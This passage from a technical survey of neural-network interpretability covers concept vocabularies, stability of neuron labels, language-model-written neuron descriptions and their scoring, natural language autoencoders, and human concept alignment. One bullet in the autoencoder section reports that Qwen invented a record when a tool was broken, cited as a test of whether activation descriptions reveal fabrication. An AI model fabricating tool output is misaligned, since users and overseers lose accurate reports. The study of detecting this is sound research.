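| Ten example photos, no concepts | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Participants took longer when given more concepts but didn't guess better, and their guesses were hardly better than those of people who saw only example photos. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit comes mainly from asking participants which explanations they preferred: 82% chose those with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. No participant worked with 64 concepts in the main task. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect developers looking for a fault to accept longer explanations.

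### Specialised terms and everyday terms

Researchers have built concept lists from the guidelines that dermatologists use to spot melanoma, radiologists use to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and birders use to identify species. Canizales and colleagues mention all three as sources of vocabulary but don't compare them with everyday terms.

La Rosa and Gilpin labelled 2,048 neurons of their bird network in three ways, and 100 people rated the explanations from 1 to 5, which allows a rough comparison. A concept is aligned if it appears in the highlighted parts of the pictures, and relevant if it helps with the task.

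| Source of the labels | IoU for the strongest activity | Aligned | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene pictures with human labels | 0.052 | 3.17 | 1.51 |
| Bird photos with a fixed everyday list | 0.029 | 3.83 | 2.59 |
| Bird photos with species, colours, shapes and parts | 0.077 | 3.32 | 4.30 |

The scene pictures produced labels such as "pool table" and "car" for neurons in a network trained only to tell birds apart. These neurons may really respond to pool tables, but nobody using the network to identify birds needs to know that. The everyday list produced labels such as "bird" and "animal". People rated these as the best aligned, which is unsurprising because every photo showed a bird, but they found the specialised terms, which tell the reader more, much more relevant.

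The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because the everyday list also came with a different segmentation model. The raters also weren't birders, so we can't tell from the ratings whether specialists would accept the specialised labels. To test the effects of vocabulary and expertise, researchers would need to keep the predicates, pictures and segmentation model fixed, and have specialists and lay readers use each set of labels to predict when a predicate is true.

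Specialists can also disagree about where a concept occurs. Suppose two radiologists outline "opacity" on the same scans and their outlines have an IoU of 0.6. A predicate that matches one radiologist perfectly then scores only 0.6 against the other, for an average of 0.8. No predicate can average higher, because one minus IoU is a distance metric and the radiologists are 0.4 apart, so a predicate's distances from them must add up to at least 0.4. An average of 0.75 would be poor if the specialists agreed completely, but here it would be close to the best possible. Researchers should therefore report how well the specialists agree alongside how well the predicate matches them.

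### What a stability guarantee covers

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the probe pictures as a random sample from a larger population. They ask how far a concept's score on the sample could be from its score on the whole population. For accuracy, with $n$ pictures and $|C|$ concepts, the two differ by at most

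$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every concept at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 pictures, 1,000 concepts and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is 0.023. The concept that the program picks is then at most $2r$, or about 0.05, worse than the best concept on the list. With a million concepts $r$ would be only 0.030, so a longer list adds little sampling error.

For IoU, $n$ counts only the pictures in which the neuron is active or the concept is present. With 500 such pictures, $r$ rises to 0.10, which is too wide to separate most rival labels. Accuracy stabilized with the fewest pictures in Yan and colleagues' simulations, but that isn't a reason to choose it, because it failed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests.

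Yan and colleagues also measure how often a neuron's label changes when the sample does. They draw a new set of the same size from the probe pictures, allowing repeats, and label the neuron again. After 100 rounds, they collect the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 rounds. If a neuron came out as "sea" 60 times, "water" 36 times and "boat" 4 times, the set would be {sea, water}. Unlike a single label, this set shows which alternatives the data can't rule out. When they tested a ResNet-50 this way, Network Dissection gave fairly stable and concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match units with words, gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

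They give a formula for the probability that the set contains the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score beats every rival's by some margin $\Delta$. For accuracy, their results limit the chance of a wrong label in any one round to

$$p = 2|C|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 pictures and a margin of 0.05, $p$ is about 0.7%. With a margin of 0.03, the formula gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing. Labels such as "sea" and "water" can have very similar scores, so the guarantee is weakest for choices between a specific label and a more general one.

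The proof also wrongly treats the 100 rounds as independent, when they all draw on the same original pictures. If those pictures are unrepresentative, most of the rounds can be wrong together. The set is still useful for showing how sensitive a label is to the sample, but the stated probability is less certain than it looks.

Even a complete proof would cover only new samples from the same population. Resampling ADE20k a hundred times would not add the horse images found in Pascal, so neuron 239 could be labelled "pool table" every time. Resampling also can't add "shop window" to a concept list that lacks it. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly detects lung opacity but actually responds to one hospital's markings. If all the probe scans came from that hospital, and the markings tended to appear on scans showing opacity, resampling would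 keep producing the label "lung opacity". Scans from a second hospital could reveal the mistake.

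## Descriptions written by language models

A language model can describe a neuron using concepts that nobody put on a prepared list. For example, it could have written "vertical rails" for the neuron that Mu and Andreas's program described with cradles, buses and fire escapes. Letting a model write the description mostly moves the choice of vocabulary from the list to the examples the model sees, the instructions it gets and the concepts it already has.

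### From examples to a score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual procedure in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It has four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the network and collect excerpts that strongly activate the unit.
2. Show them to a language model, the explainer, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second model, the simulator, which predicts the unit's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word) of other excerpts.
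4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_i$ over all tokens:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that GPT-4's simulations of 400 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL scored only 0.160 on average. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0.

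Correlation ignores scale, but scale matters when a threshold determines whether a hidden predicate is true. If the real activations on three tokens are 0, 2 and 4 and the predicted activations are 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is 1. But with a threshold of 3, the predicate is true for the third token, while the predicted activations never reach the threshold.

Two cheaper scoring methods use yes-or-no questions instead. In detection, a model reads the description and judges whether each excerpt activates the unit. In fuzzing, the model sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names OpenAI's simulation and EleutherAI's Delphi system, which uses detection, as the two dominant approaches, and reports that Delphi costs about 150 times less. Detection is closer to testing a hidden predicate, but it usually compares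 a unit's strongest excerpts with random ones. This leaves out most inputs near the threshold, where a translation is most likely to fail.

Researchers now use these methods on a large scale. In November 2026, the website Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Many descriptions are of units from sparse autoencoders. Some evaluations skip the prediction step. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, GPT-4o received each unit's most activating contexts and returned a description and an interpretability score. The researchers checked its annotations against people's, but a good score still doesn't show that the description predicts anything.

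### Several meanings for one neuron

A single description of a neuron that responds to several things will be either vague or incomplete. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore have GPT-4o write long raw descriptions and split them into single conditions. A program groups similar conditions, and each group counts as one meaning. GPT-4o then rewords a representative of each group, writing eight candidates per round for up to five rounds, and the best is chosen by a simulator's correlation score.

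They applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three language models. The average number of meanings per neuron ranged from 2.2 to 5.5, depending on the layer and model. Rewording raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. Some gain is expected, because the baseline was the same system without rewording, which did not choose its descriptions by this score. The procedure also relies on text that strongly activates a neuron, so it provides little evidence about whether the neuron stays inactive on other text.

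The worked examples suggest that the number of meanings NeuronScope assigns to a neuron is unreliable. An older method described neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B as responding to certain American cities, including Corvallis, Fort Collins, Rolla and Orono. NeuronScope gave it three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns known for notable institutions, and any town in the world. Rolla has a university, so each meaning includes the one before it, and the three are levels of detail rather than separate meanings. All eight cities in the older description have universities, so "American university towns" might fit better than any of the three.

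For neuron 8893 in the same layer, one of GPT-4o's three raw descriptions was about calculation. None of the six final descriptions mentions calculation, so a possible meaning was lost. One of the six refers to empty double curly brackets. Excerpts elsewhere in the paper show that the system uses double curly brackets to highlight activating tokens, so this description is probably about the prompt's highlighting. Five rounds of rewording did not remove it.

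### Names from weights and tokens

A description based on the examples that activate a unit most strongly can miss its weaker activity. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for meanings in a neuron's weights instead. They score every token in the model's vocabulary against these weights. For a neuron with one clear meaning, a few tokens tend to get extreme scores and the rest score near zero. Their method, ROTATE, searches near the neuron's weights for directions with this pattern, and each new search excludes tokens already found.

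In ROTATE, a language model describes each direction from its top 50 tokens and some activating examples, and the researchers combine these into one description of the neuron. In direct comparisons, the combined descriptions won two to three times as often as those from methods that start with activating inputs. To test individual directions, a model wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't, and the researchers checked whether the first group activated the neuron more. Between 46% and 71% of directions passed, depending on the layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. ROTATE is thus good at finding meanings that activating examples miss, though it is biased towards those that show up as a set of tokens.

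Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, need no describing model at all. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which decides which units are active, and a decoder, which rebuilds the original activity by adding up one direction for each active unit. VASAE names a unit after the token whose embedding $w_v$ (the list of numbers that the model uses for token $v$) is closest in direction to the unit's decoder direction $d_i$:

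$$\text{name}_i = \underset{v}{\arg\max}\ \cos(d_i, w_v), \qquad s_i = \max_v\, \cos(d_i, w_v)$$

Any autoencoder's units can get names this way, but in an ordinary one the closest token is usually a poor match, with $s_i$ around 0.1 to 0.2. VASAE therefore changes the training objective to

$$\text{reconstruction error} - \lambda \cdot \text{average of } s_i$$

so that directions move towards tokens while they still reconstruct the activity. In GPT-2-small, between 89% and 94% of units in every layer but the last reached an $s_i$ of at least 0.8, and reconstruction was as good as before. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 92.8% did, but few did in the final layer. Forcing each direction to equal a token embedding exactly ruined the reconstruction.

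These numbers show that the training worked, but not that the names are good translations. In Llama's first layer, 119,016 closely matched units share 77,371 names, so many of the names apply to more than one unit. More importantly, the name comes from the decoder, while the encoder determines when the unit is active. A unit named "Street" adds a direction similar to the embedding of "Street", but its predicate could be true of different words. The sentence "The cafe is located on Baker Street" activated units with names such as "located" and "corner", which is encouraging but is only one example. Zhang, Yu and colleagues warn that a token name is a starting point for inspection, not an explanation.

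### From the description back to the unit

A good translation should let someone identify the unit it describes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested this on 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, using 168,964 single tokens without surrounding text. They showed Claude Haiku 5.5 a set of 30 tokens that activated a unit and 30 that didn't, and it wrote a rule of at most 20 words or answered that there was no clear pattern. In a separate query, they gave it only the rule, and it picked out the new tokens that satisfied the rule.

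The model wrote a rule for 79% of randomly chosen units, but only 26% of the units had a rule that passed the test on new tokens. A rule passed if the share of activating tokens it accepted and the share of other tokens it rejected averaged at least 75%. Even this test is lenient for units that are rarely active, because a rule that wrongly accepts only a small share of the other tokens can still be wrong about most of the tokens it accepts, as with the label "buffet". For example, a rule for a unit associated with the letter "b" scored 0.93 on the new tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The unit was also active for tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox".

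To go from a rule back to a unit, the researchers took all the tokens the rule accepts and looked for the smallest unit active on at least 70% of them. This recovered the original unit for 46% of the rules written for single units. The result depends heavily on how the unit is chosen. In a separate group of rules about units associated with letters, this method recovered the original unit for 26% of the rules, while choosing the unit with the best F1 recovered it for 66%.

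The most striking failures involved pairs of units. The researchers took 120 pairs that were often active together and had the model describe the tokens that activated both. For 37 pairs, the description had an F1 above 0.7. For 24 of these, going from the description back to a unit led to a third, much larger unit. One description was of farming terms but led to a unit for everyday German, French, Spanish and Portuguese nouns. A language model judged 23 of the 24 third units and considered 12 unrelated to the description.

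This does not show that 24 of 37 descriptions of *units* are bad. The tokens two units share are almost never exactly the tokens of a third, so there was usually no single unit to return to. Requiring 70% coverage also favours large units. The 46% is better evidence about single units. Because the tokens had no context, a unit that responds to sarcasm, for example, could not have received a good description in this study.

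The same experiment gives a reason not to let a language model score descriptions by impression. When a model judged whether an overlap captured what the two units had in common, it answered yes for 38% of the well-described overlaps and 37% of the others, so its judgments did not help predict which rules would work on new tokens.

### Changing the explainer, the examples or the scorer

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a unit's score depends on the procedure. They changed the explainer from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o-mini, drew different activating examples, used different text collections, or reworded the description. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They report the intraclass correlation,

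$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between units}}{\text{variance between units} + \text{variance within units}}$$

which is 1 if every unit keeps its score and about 0 if a repeat with the change gives no information about which units score well. Each cell below gives the ICC for units of Pythia-160M and then Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
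| Wording | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| Text collection | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | 0.18 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 |

For detection and simulation, switching the explainer affects individual units' scores much less than drawing different examples from the same text collection. Average scores hide these changes because some units' scores rise while others fall. Across four text collections, Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Changing the text collection can lower the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a good reason, since a unit may respond only to computer code, but that reason doesn't apply to a new draw from the same collection. The descriptions remained similar even when their scores changed a lot, so comparing two descriptions is not a substitute for testing them.

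A description's score also depends on the model used as the scorer. When Chen replaced GPT-4 with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, the average correlation for the same descriptions of the same 400 GPT-2 XL neurons rose from 0.160 to 0.197. On new web text for 49 sparse autoencoder units, Jev scored 0.331 and the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194. A low score may therefore mean that the description is bad or that the scorer can't use it.

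None of these comparisons shows whether the explainer and scorer make the same mistake. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5 both to write the rules and to apply them. If the model counted "ritual" and "sacrifice" as religious both when it wrote the rule "religious words" and when it applied it, the rule would score well even if a human reader would exclude both words. Having people apply a sample of the rules would reveal such shared mistakes, and using a scorer from a different developer might.

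The instructions also restrict the vocabulary. A 20-word limit rules out some accurate descriptions for being too long, much as the penalty $\lambda$ that Geng and colleagues put on long formulas does. NeuronScope's prompt includes the rule that a neuron's activity can depend only on earlier words. This is true of these networks and excludes many wrong answers, but a person had to know it and add it to the prompt.

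### High scores without a description

Chen also asked how well one could score without reading the description. In the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stored for 500 GPT-2-small units, the non-activating excerpts have an average of 3.6 marked tokens and the activating ones have 1.9. Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. Within a test, all the non-activating excerpts have the same number of marks. If one knows this number, answering "no" for every excerpt that has it gives a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

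Simulation tests can contain similar clues. Neuronpedia's excerpts are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so 91.3% of activating excerpts peak at the ninth token. Predicting activity only at the ninth token gives an average correlation of 0.732, regardless of the unit or description.

The language models may not have used these clues. When Chen gave both kinds of excerpt the same distribution of marks, the score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original models, changed by only 0.001. There is also good evidence that the descriptions contain real information. On the new web text, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere, Jev's correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions swapped between units. But a score of 0.7 or 85% means little by itself. Chen recommends reporting it beside the best score possible without the description, and checking that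 swapped descriptions don't reach that level.

Another test, from *SAEExplainer* (2026), uses new texts instead of stored excerpts. A language model writes five texts that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the researchers run them through the network. Like Dalal and colleagues' test with Google pictures, this test can catch descriptions that are wrong or too broad, but it can miss ones that are too narrow. *SAEExplainer* also has a model pick out the text produced when researchers artificially activate the unit. This tests the unit's effect on the output, which may differ from the condition that makes its predicate true.

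### Prose about a whole internal state

The newest methods describe all of a layer's activity at one position in the text, rather than the activity of a single unit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the main one, the natural language autoencoder. It has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer turns the activity $h$ into a passage of English, and the reconstructor turns the passage back into an estimate $\hat h$. Training rewards a small squared difference $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$.

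Natural language autoencoders come closest to removing the choice of vocabulary, because nobody supplies a list of concepts or asks what a unit means. A verbalizer describes the network's activity in a passage of text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activity from that passage. Training checks only how good the reconstruction is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that versions for three Claude models recover about 60% to 80% of the variation in activity, but points out that this figure measures how closely vectors match, not whether the descriptions are true. If the verbalizer wrote "French poem" for every German poem and "German poem" for every French one, the reconstructor could learn to reverse the swap, and the reconstruction would be just as good.

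Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore tested whether the prose helps people find out things they can verify. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

- **Unreported knowledge.** Qwen had to state a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. It was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activity than when it read the text, for almost all of 32 ways of asking.
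- **Misleading hints.** A judge read the description and decided whether a marked wrong answer had caused Qwen's error. Scores improved in the first 100 training steps but not afterwards, even with better versions of the method.
- **Fabrication.** When Qwen invented a record because a tool was broken, some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use them to compare methods.

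Longer training can make the descriptions less useful. After the early stages, scores fell on the book periods and on a test of whether the descriptions mention a plausible technique for solving a mathematics problem, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing note that repeating the input text word for word would also satisfy the training objective.

A description of a whole state doesn't show when neuron 489 is above its threshold. One could compare descriptions of many states where the predicate is true with descriptions of many where it is false, but the descriptions may omit the relevant difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested activity made by adding and subtracting word representations, as in analogies. The descriptions mostly named the resulting word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one, so a predicate that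 depends on something being absent could be hard to translate this way.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by adding 50 training steps in which a language model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false.

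## Whether readers share and can use the translated terms

An accurate description of a unit can still be useless or misleading to its reader. "Intraepithelial" might be the right word for a predicate in a network that examines tissue samples. A pathologist would know what to look for, but most patients wouldn't. Familiar words can be worse, because a reader who understands "opacity" differently from the writer has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

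Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat this as a problem of communication. They argue that a network is interpretable only to a particular person, and only if the names in its explanations mean what that person takes them to mean. They turn this idea into a testable definition.

### What has to match

Factors $G$ in the world produce an input $X$, such as a photo of an apple. The network turns the photo into a representation $Z$, the units that appear in its explanations. A person describes the same photo with concepts $H$, such as "red" or "large". Concept alignment is a property of the map from $H$ to $Z$.

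The factors in $G$ need not match the person's concepts. Nearly all shoppers have the concept "red", but few could name the biological processes that make an apple look ripe. A colour-blind person can't see some of the differences in wavelength that helped produce the photo. So even if a network's units tracked the true causes perfectly, as disentanglement researchers hope, a shopper might still be unable to interpret them.

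Let $h_1, h_2, \dots$ be the person's concepts and $z_j$ the activation of unit $j$. The units are aligned if each can be written as

$$z_j = \mu_j\big(h_{\pi(j)},\, n_j\big)$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out the one concept that unit $j$ follows, $n_j$ is random noise, and every concept has at least one unit. As long as that concept stays fixed, changing anything else in the picture must leave the unit unchanged. And as the concept increases, the unit's average activation must always rise or always fall.

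Suppose someone describes apples only by size $s$ and redness $r$, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows four networks with two units each.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| $3s + 1$ | $r^2$ | Yes |
| $1 - s$ | $r$ | Yes, though unit 1 falls as size increases |
| $s + r$ | $s - r$ | No, each unit mixes size and redness |
| $s$ | $(r - 0.5)^2$ | No, entirely green and entirely red apples look the same to unit 2 |

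The network with $(r - 0.5)^2$ is disentangled, since each unit depends on one concept. But "redness" would still be a bad name for its second unit, because a high activation could mean either very red or not red at all.

The network with $1 - s$ meets the definition because the definition allows either direction. Someone who increases an apple's size will see the unit's activation fall, and can name the unit accordingly. But a predicate that requires a high activation of this unit is true for small apples, so "large" would be the wrong label. The definition also allows a network that reverses both inputs of an XOR rule, which is the reasoning shortcut that remains possible when a network reads each input separately. Someone therefore still needs to check the direction of aligned units before naming the predicate.

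Alignment doesn't determine the cutoff either. If a unit computes $r^2$, where $r$ is an apple's redness, and the predicate's threshold is 0.25, the predicate is true for every apple with a redness of at least 0.5. A reader who calls apples red only from 0.7 upwards will disagree about those between 0.5 and 0.7. If redness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is 20% of apples, even though the unit's output depends only on redness.

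Marconato and colleagues imagine a person with a knob for each concept and a display of the units. The person turns the "redness" knob, sees which unit moves, and names that unit "redness". In practice, researchers do this with labelled inputs. If the units are aligned with the concepts, one turn of each knob is enough, so 20 yes-or-no concepts take about 20 tests. If the units scramble the concepts in an arbitrary but reversible way, working out the mapping could take up to $2^{20}$ examples, or about a million.

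### When one concept leaks into another

A unit can predict its own concept well and also carry information about a different one, which researchers call concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues give an example that uses pictures of one white shape on a black background. Researchers train units to predict the shape and its size, with complete labels for both, on pictures where the shape is always in the centre. They then freeze the units and train a classifier to use them to tell whether a shape is nearer the top right corner or the bottom left. Shape and size are irrelevant to this task, so if the classifier does better than chance, the units must also contain information about position.

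The measure of leakage is the advantage that the units give to the best possible classifier:

$$\Lambda = \max_{q}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(y \mid z)\big] - \max_{r}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ln r(y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $q$ is a classifier given the units, and $r$ is a classifier given no input. If the two corners are equally common, the best $r$ gives each a probability of one half and scores $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$. If $q$ uses the units to give one corner a probability of 0.8, and that corner is correct 80% of the time, $q$ scores $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.500$. Leakage is the difference, 0.193.

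Leakage matters for hidden predicates because of how NeuroLogic sets thresholds. Suppose a network tells dogs from cats, every animal pictured has a tail, and a unit labelled "tail" has an activation of 0.9 for dogs, 0.6 for cats and 0 for pictures without a tail. With a threshold of 0.5, the predicate matches the word "tail" perfectly, but its purity for the class "dog" is only 1, which is useless because every cat passes too. NeuroLogic would choose a threshold of 0.9, which raises purity to 2 but makes the predicate false for every cat. Checking the unit against tail labels at the lower threshold would not reveal this mismatch.

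A test for leakage can also miss it. Marconato and colleagues argue that if $\Lambda$ is zero, the units contain no information about the irrelevant factors, but their proof uses an inequality from information theory in the wrong direction. For example, if the "size" unit leaks a shape's vertical position and the classifier has to tell left from right, $\Lambda$ is zero despite the leak. It is true that units with no information about the irrelevant factors have no leakage on any such task. To rule out leakage, researchers would therefore need to try several tasks, and they can only try the ones they think of.

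### What the definition assumes about people

In its simplest form, the definition assumes that people have a fixed set of concepts and can vary each one independently. Marconato and colleagues relax the second assumption in two ways. They allow a group of units to represent a group of concepts together, as when two units give an object's position as a distance and an angle instead of as two coordinates. They also allow concepts to cause one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so someone who changes the temperature will expect the unit for colour to change too.

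For groups of units, the person must also be able to anticipate how the units change when the concepts do. This ability depends on the person's knowledge and mental capacity, so it can't be settled mathematically, and Marconato and colleagues leave it to user studies. They also say that alignment doesn't guarantee understanding, since a reader may be inattentive, confused or overloaded. Alignment doesn't have to be perfect either. People communicate without agreeing exactly on what every word means, and if a network sorts apples, its concept of red needs to match the reader's but its concept of blue doesn't.

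To measure alignment, they suggest one score for whether other concepts affect a unit and another for whether the unit moves in only one direction as its own concept increases. The second score compares pairs of inputs and uses a rank correlation to check whether larger changes in the concept go with larger changes in the unit. This is stricter than their definition. If a unit's activation is $r^2$, where $r$ is redness, raising $r$ from 0 to 0.3 changes the activation by 0.09, while the smaller step from 0.8 to 1 changes it by 0.36, so an aligned unit would score below the maximum. Correlating the ranks of $r$ and the unit's average activation would avoid this. None of the existing scores handle concepts that affect one another.

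All such scores need labels from the person who will read the explanation. Crowd workers can't supply a pathologist's concepts, and labels collected from online sources or language models may mix several people's meanings. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting the result with a few labels from the reader. It is still unclear how few are enough, and the number depends on how much people's concepts differ.

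### Five people name the same features

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) had five people name features of a network that recognises birds, to find out how much people differ. For each of 12 species, the researchers trained a small extra network that reproduced the original's score from only five features. In each picture, they kept the features that supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence and highlighted the relevant regions, which gave 1,502 regions in 691 pictures. The five people sorted each species' regions into groups and named the groups however they liked, without knowing which feature each region came from. They could leave regions unnamed.

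For most species, annotators left between 20% and 40% of the regions unnamed, often because the highlight fell on the edge of the picture or on unclear background. Most pictures had at least one named region, but most annotators named every region in fewer than half of the pictures. The annotators largely agreed about which regions to name. The most common result was that all five named a region, and the next most common was that none did.

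The names did not correspond closely to the features. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues measured this with purity, the share of items in a group that belong to its most common category (unrelated to NeuroLogic's score). On average, 66% of a named concept's regions came from its most common feature, and only 52% of a feature's named regions had its most common name. Someone who gave each feature a single name would therefore be wrong about nearly half of its named regions. (The figures for the 12 species average 71% and 57%, so the overall figures may use a different weighting.)

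High purity can also have a trivial cause. The northern fulmar had the highest score from concepts to features, 90%, but its pictures averaged only 1.22 highlighted regions each. One feature probably supplied most of those regions. If so, almost any way of grouping them would have scored well.

To compare two annotators, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched their groups one-to-one so that the matched groups shared as many regions as possible. In one example, two people had each named the same 56 regions. The best matching paired "open wing" with "wing" (23 shared regions), "eye" with "eye" (12) and "nose" with "beak" (7), for 42 of 56, or 75%. Agreement rises to 54 of 56 if one person's group can match several of the other's, as when "eye" covers regions that the other person split between "eye" and "head".

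| Measure, averaged over pairs of annotators and species | Result |
|---|---|
| Regions named by both, out of those named by either | 79% |
| Agreement with groups paired one to one | 78% |
| Agreement when one group may match several | 91% |
| Paired groups whose names mean the same (weighted by size) | 57% |
| Paired groups whose names mean the same or where one name includes the other | 98% |

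So people often grouped the same regions together but gave the groups different names. Across all species combined, only about 45% of the regions that both people named were in paired groups whose names meant the same thing. Most of the other names differed in level of detail. The 98% figure is generous because it counts "wing" and "wing and eye" as compatible. An auditor who wants to know whether a network looks at the eye would not treat the two as interchangeable.

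The agreement figures aren't corrected for chance either. Two people who each put 80% of the regions in one group and 20% in another at random would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of them. The 78% is less impressive, then, for species with one dominant group, such as the black-capped vireo, where one annotator's explanation was only "eye" for 88% of the pictures. With only five annotators, we also can't tell how a sixth would have named the regions, or whether experienced birders would agree more.

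### Programs with missing names

Experiments on logic programs allow a cleaner test of what a name contributes. In inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, a computer learns logical rules from examples. Some of these systems invent predicates, adding conditions to the original vocabulary to make the rules shorter. A system given only "mother" and "father" needs four rules to define a grandparent and eight to define a great-grandparent. If it invents a predicate `p1`, true when one person is the mother or father of another, it needs three rules for either definition, including two that define `p1`.

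People would call `p1` "parent", but nothing leads the computer to use that name. An invented predicate is therefore like a hidden predicate with a readable definition but no meaningful name, and researchers can rename it without changing anything else.

Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, tested this on 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog. Each student saw programs that defined four relations without naming them: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Half of each student's programs included the invented predicate `p1`. The rules used "mother" and "father" for some students and `q1` and `q2` for others. Some students had to name the relation before answering seven questions about who was related to whom, and others named it afterwards.

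One definition of the comprehensibility of a program $P$ for a population $S$ is the average accuracy with which members of $S$ can use $P$ to classify new cases after studying it briefly. A program can therefore be comprehensible to one group and not to another, but each group's score is an ordinary measurement.

Students did better where the invented predicate made the program more compact, and anonymous predicates also affected their understanding. Those who could match a predicate with a relation they already knew scored higher too. This correlation doesn't show that naming helps, because understanding a program makes its predicates easier to name. The comparison between naming before and after the questions is a better test. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), a review of what makes rules understandable, reports that Schmid and colleagues could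 not confirm that encouraging people to think of meaningful names improved comprehension, possibly because people do this anyway. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students, some wrote names beside the predicates before answering, without being asked.

The pilot also suggests that experts can do without names that other readers need. Its participants had a strong background in logic and Prolog, and 13 of the 16 answered every question correctly. Most could name all the relations whether they had seen "mother" and "father" or `q1` and `q2`. This is weak evidence because the group was small and the questions were evidently too easy for it.

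A later experiment tested whether learned rules can teach people something they would not have worked out themselves. Participants could not learn a relational concept from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly once they had the definition that a logic-learning system produced. This suggests that a translation can use a concept that is new to the reader if its definition uses terms the reader already knows.

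*Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to suggest names for unnamed predicates, which are hard to understand and reuse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the idea a research programme rather than a finished result. It notes that formal verification can show that an invented predicate is consistent with the stated premises, but not that it corresponds to a real regularity in nature. If a language model renames `p1` "guardian", readers may also rely on what they know about guardians instead of reading the definition, a risk that the name `p1` doesn't carry.

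### Predicting what a network will answer

Most readers of an explanation want to know what the network will do next. Geng and colleagues tested VisionLogic on this in an experiment with 465 people. Participants studied pictures together with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new pictures without explanations. There were three rounds, with 5, 10 and 15 pictures to study and seven to predict each time. Each person saw only one kind of explanation and did only one of three tasks:

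- **Husky or wolf:** find a bias in the network. A biased network might, for example, call any dog in snow a wolf.
- **Otter or beaver:** find a strategy that is not obvious to an untrained person.
- **Kit fox or red fox:** understand when the network makes mistakes.

The comparison groups saw no explanation, a simple heat map, or regions chosen by ACE or CRAFT, two established methods for finding visual concepts. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds.

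| Task | No explanation | Heat map | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
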